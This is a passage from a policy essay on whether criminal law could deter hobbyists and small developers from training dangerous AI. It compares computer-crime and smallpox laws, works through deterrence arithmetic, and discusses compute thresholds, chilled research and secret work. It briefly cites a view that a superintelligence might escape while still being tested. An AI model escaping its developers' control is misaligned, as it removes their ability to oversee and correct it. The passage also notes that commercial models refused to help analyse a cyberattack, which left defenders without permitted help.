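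| Law | What it punishes | What prosecutors must prove about the offender's mind | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Sending code that damages a computer | Intent to cause damage | Usually 10 years for a first offence |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, supplying tools | Supplying a tool for hacking | Intent that someone will use it in a crime, or belief that this is likely | 2 years |
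| UK Computer Misuse Act, serious damage | An unauthorised act that causes or risks serious damage | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, plus intent or recklessness | 14 years, or life in the worst cases |
| US biological weapons law | Possessing a biological agent as a weapon | Knowledge, and the purpose of using it as a weapon | Life |
| US smallpox law | Making or possessing the smallpox virus without permission | Knowledge | Life, with a minimum of 25 years |

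The three computer crime laws fit a criminal who uses AI to attack a bank or supplies the tool for the attack. They fit an experimenter badly, because the experimenter intended no damage and did not believe that anyone was likely to commit a crime with the model. Recklessness fits better, but it usually means ignoring a known risk. Terrorism laws, like the biological weapons law, depend largely on purpose. In Britain, possessing an object is a crime if the circumstances reasonably suggest a terrorist purpose, which might cover a model found with plans for an attack but not one built as a hobby.

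The smallpox law is the closest model for a ban on dangerous AI. A scientist who makes the virus without permission commits a crime even if they hope to develop a better vaccine and feel certain it will never escape. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the scientist harmed anyone or meant to. The law can also be precise, since it covers any virus derived from smallpox that keeps more than 85 percent of the smallpox gene sequence, but nobody has a similar test for dangerous AI.

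### A ban with a 1 percent chance of detection

Some proposals would ban dangerous training. In a 2024 action plan written for the US State Department, the company Gladstone AI recommended making it illegal to train models using more than a certain amount of computing power. It also suggested considering a ban on publishing the parameters of powerful models, possibly with prison sentences for offenders.

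The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause a catastrophe and wants an international ban on building it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone, anywhere builds such an AI, which implies that a ban would have to cover small developers too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous progress until it can continue safely. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes an international body that would enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict some research.

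The research restrictions matter more for the three friends, since their training would not be large-scale. But a treaty binds states, so each government that joined the one proposed in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, for instance, would still need a national law to punish individuals.

Suppose a national law made such training a crime, and the police detected 1 percent of offenders, all of whom were then convicted. Deterring a careless experimenter who values a project at $20,000 would require a punishment at least as bad as losing $2 million. Suppose also that the experimenter would pay $200,000 to avoid a year in prison now and, as in the earlier example, counts each later year as 80 percent as bad as the one before.

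| Sentence | Cost to the experimenter | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $200,000 | 10% |
| 5 years | $670,000 | 3.0% |
| 10 years | $890,000 | 2.2% |
| 30 years | $1 million | 2.0% |

No prison sentence is long enough to deter this person if the chance of being caught is 1 percent. At 3 percent, a five-year sentence would be just enough. A government would therefore do better to spend money on finding developers than to threaten them with thirty years in prison. Even at 1 percent, though, a ten-year sentence could deter hobbyists whose projects are worth less than about $8,900 to them.

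The calculation leaves out people who obey the law once they know about it, as some newcomers to booting apparently did. A well-publicised ban could stop experimenters like these even if the police rarely caught anyone. It would do less to stop a developer who believes their AI is safe and thinks the law will cause deaths by delaying a cure.

The sincere researchers Byrnes describes would also be much easier to detect than other people, because they want credit and see nothing to hide, so they publish under their own names. If the authorities noticed 90 percent of forbidden publications, a fine above about $22,000 would outweigh a gain of $20,000. A ban on publishing could therefore easily deter the people whom threats about harm don't affect, unless they decided to continue in secret.

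A law that punishes only publication or release could apply too late. Byrnes expects superintelligence to appear while its developers are still testing it, and thinks it might escape before they decide to release anything.

### Where would the line be?

A criminal law has to define what people may not do. A limit on computation is clear, but it would have to be very low to catch small developers. Ten H100s running as efficiently as Grok 4's would reach 10^21 operations in about two days. A limit at that level would cover the run Byrnes imagines, but also a great many university projects and start-ups. It could still miss someone who found a method that needed even less computation.

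A ban on dangerous abilities would address the concern more directly, but developers often can't tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. An experimenter could therefore break the law by accident, and punishing accidental violations would be unfair and would not deter them. Lawmakers could instead ban training with the aim of creating general AI, but that would mostly catch people who admit to the aim. Somebody who described the same work as a robotics project might avoid prosecution. Scher accepts that it would be similarly difficult under a treaty to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

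A ban on publishing methods might not survive in court. Byrnes recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and judges ruled the restrictions unconstitutional. He thinks rules against publishing small AI experiments are so unlikely that discussing them is a waste of time.

### Chilled research and secret work

A vague or very broad law would also discourage harmless work. Suppose 100,000 people train small models, 50 of them are working on something dangerous, and fear of prosecution makes 30 percent of each group stop. The law would prevent 15 dangerous projects and about 30,000 harmless ones. If each dangerous project had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, stopping 15 of them would save $1.5 billion on average. The law would do more good than harm only if the harmless projects it prevented were worth less than $50,000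 each on average. This result depends heavily on guesses about the danger.

Some of the lost work would have made the world safer. Researchers train small models to study how AI goes wrong, and Ramakrishnan argues that publishing a model useful for hacking may sometimes help defenders more than attackers. In July, Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model to analyse the attack because the commercial ones refused. A licence for safety research would reduce the problem, but the people Byrnes worries about would be among the first to apply. They would apply in good faith, and an official might find their arguments convincing.

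The remaining objection is that people will continue in secret, where nobody can warn them about their mistakes. Suppose there are 100 equally risky developers. Twenty work in secret, and the other 80 publish their plans, which lets colleagues spot half of the dangerous errors. The total risk then equals that of 60 secret developers. If a ban drove all the remaining developers into secrecy, more than 40 of the 100 would have to quit for the total risk to fall.

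It probably matters a lot, then, whether people who stay within reach of the law have somewhere to get their models tested. A government laboratory could offer to test models confidentially and promise not to prosecute anyone who brought one in before releasing it. Many careless experimenters might accept, since they expect to pass. A believer who expected the laboratory to refuse permission would have much less reason to go.
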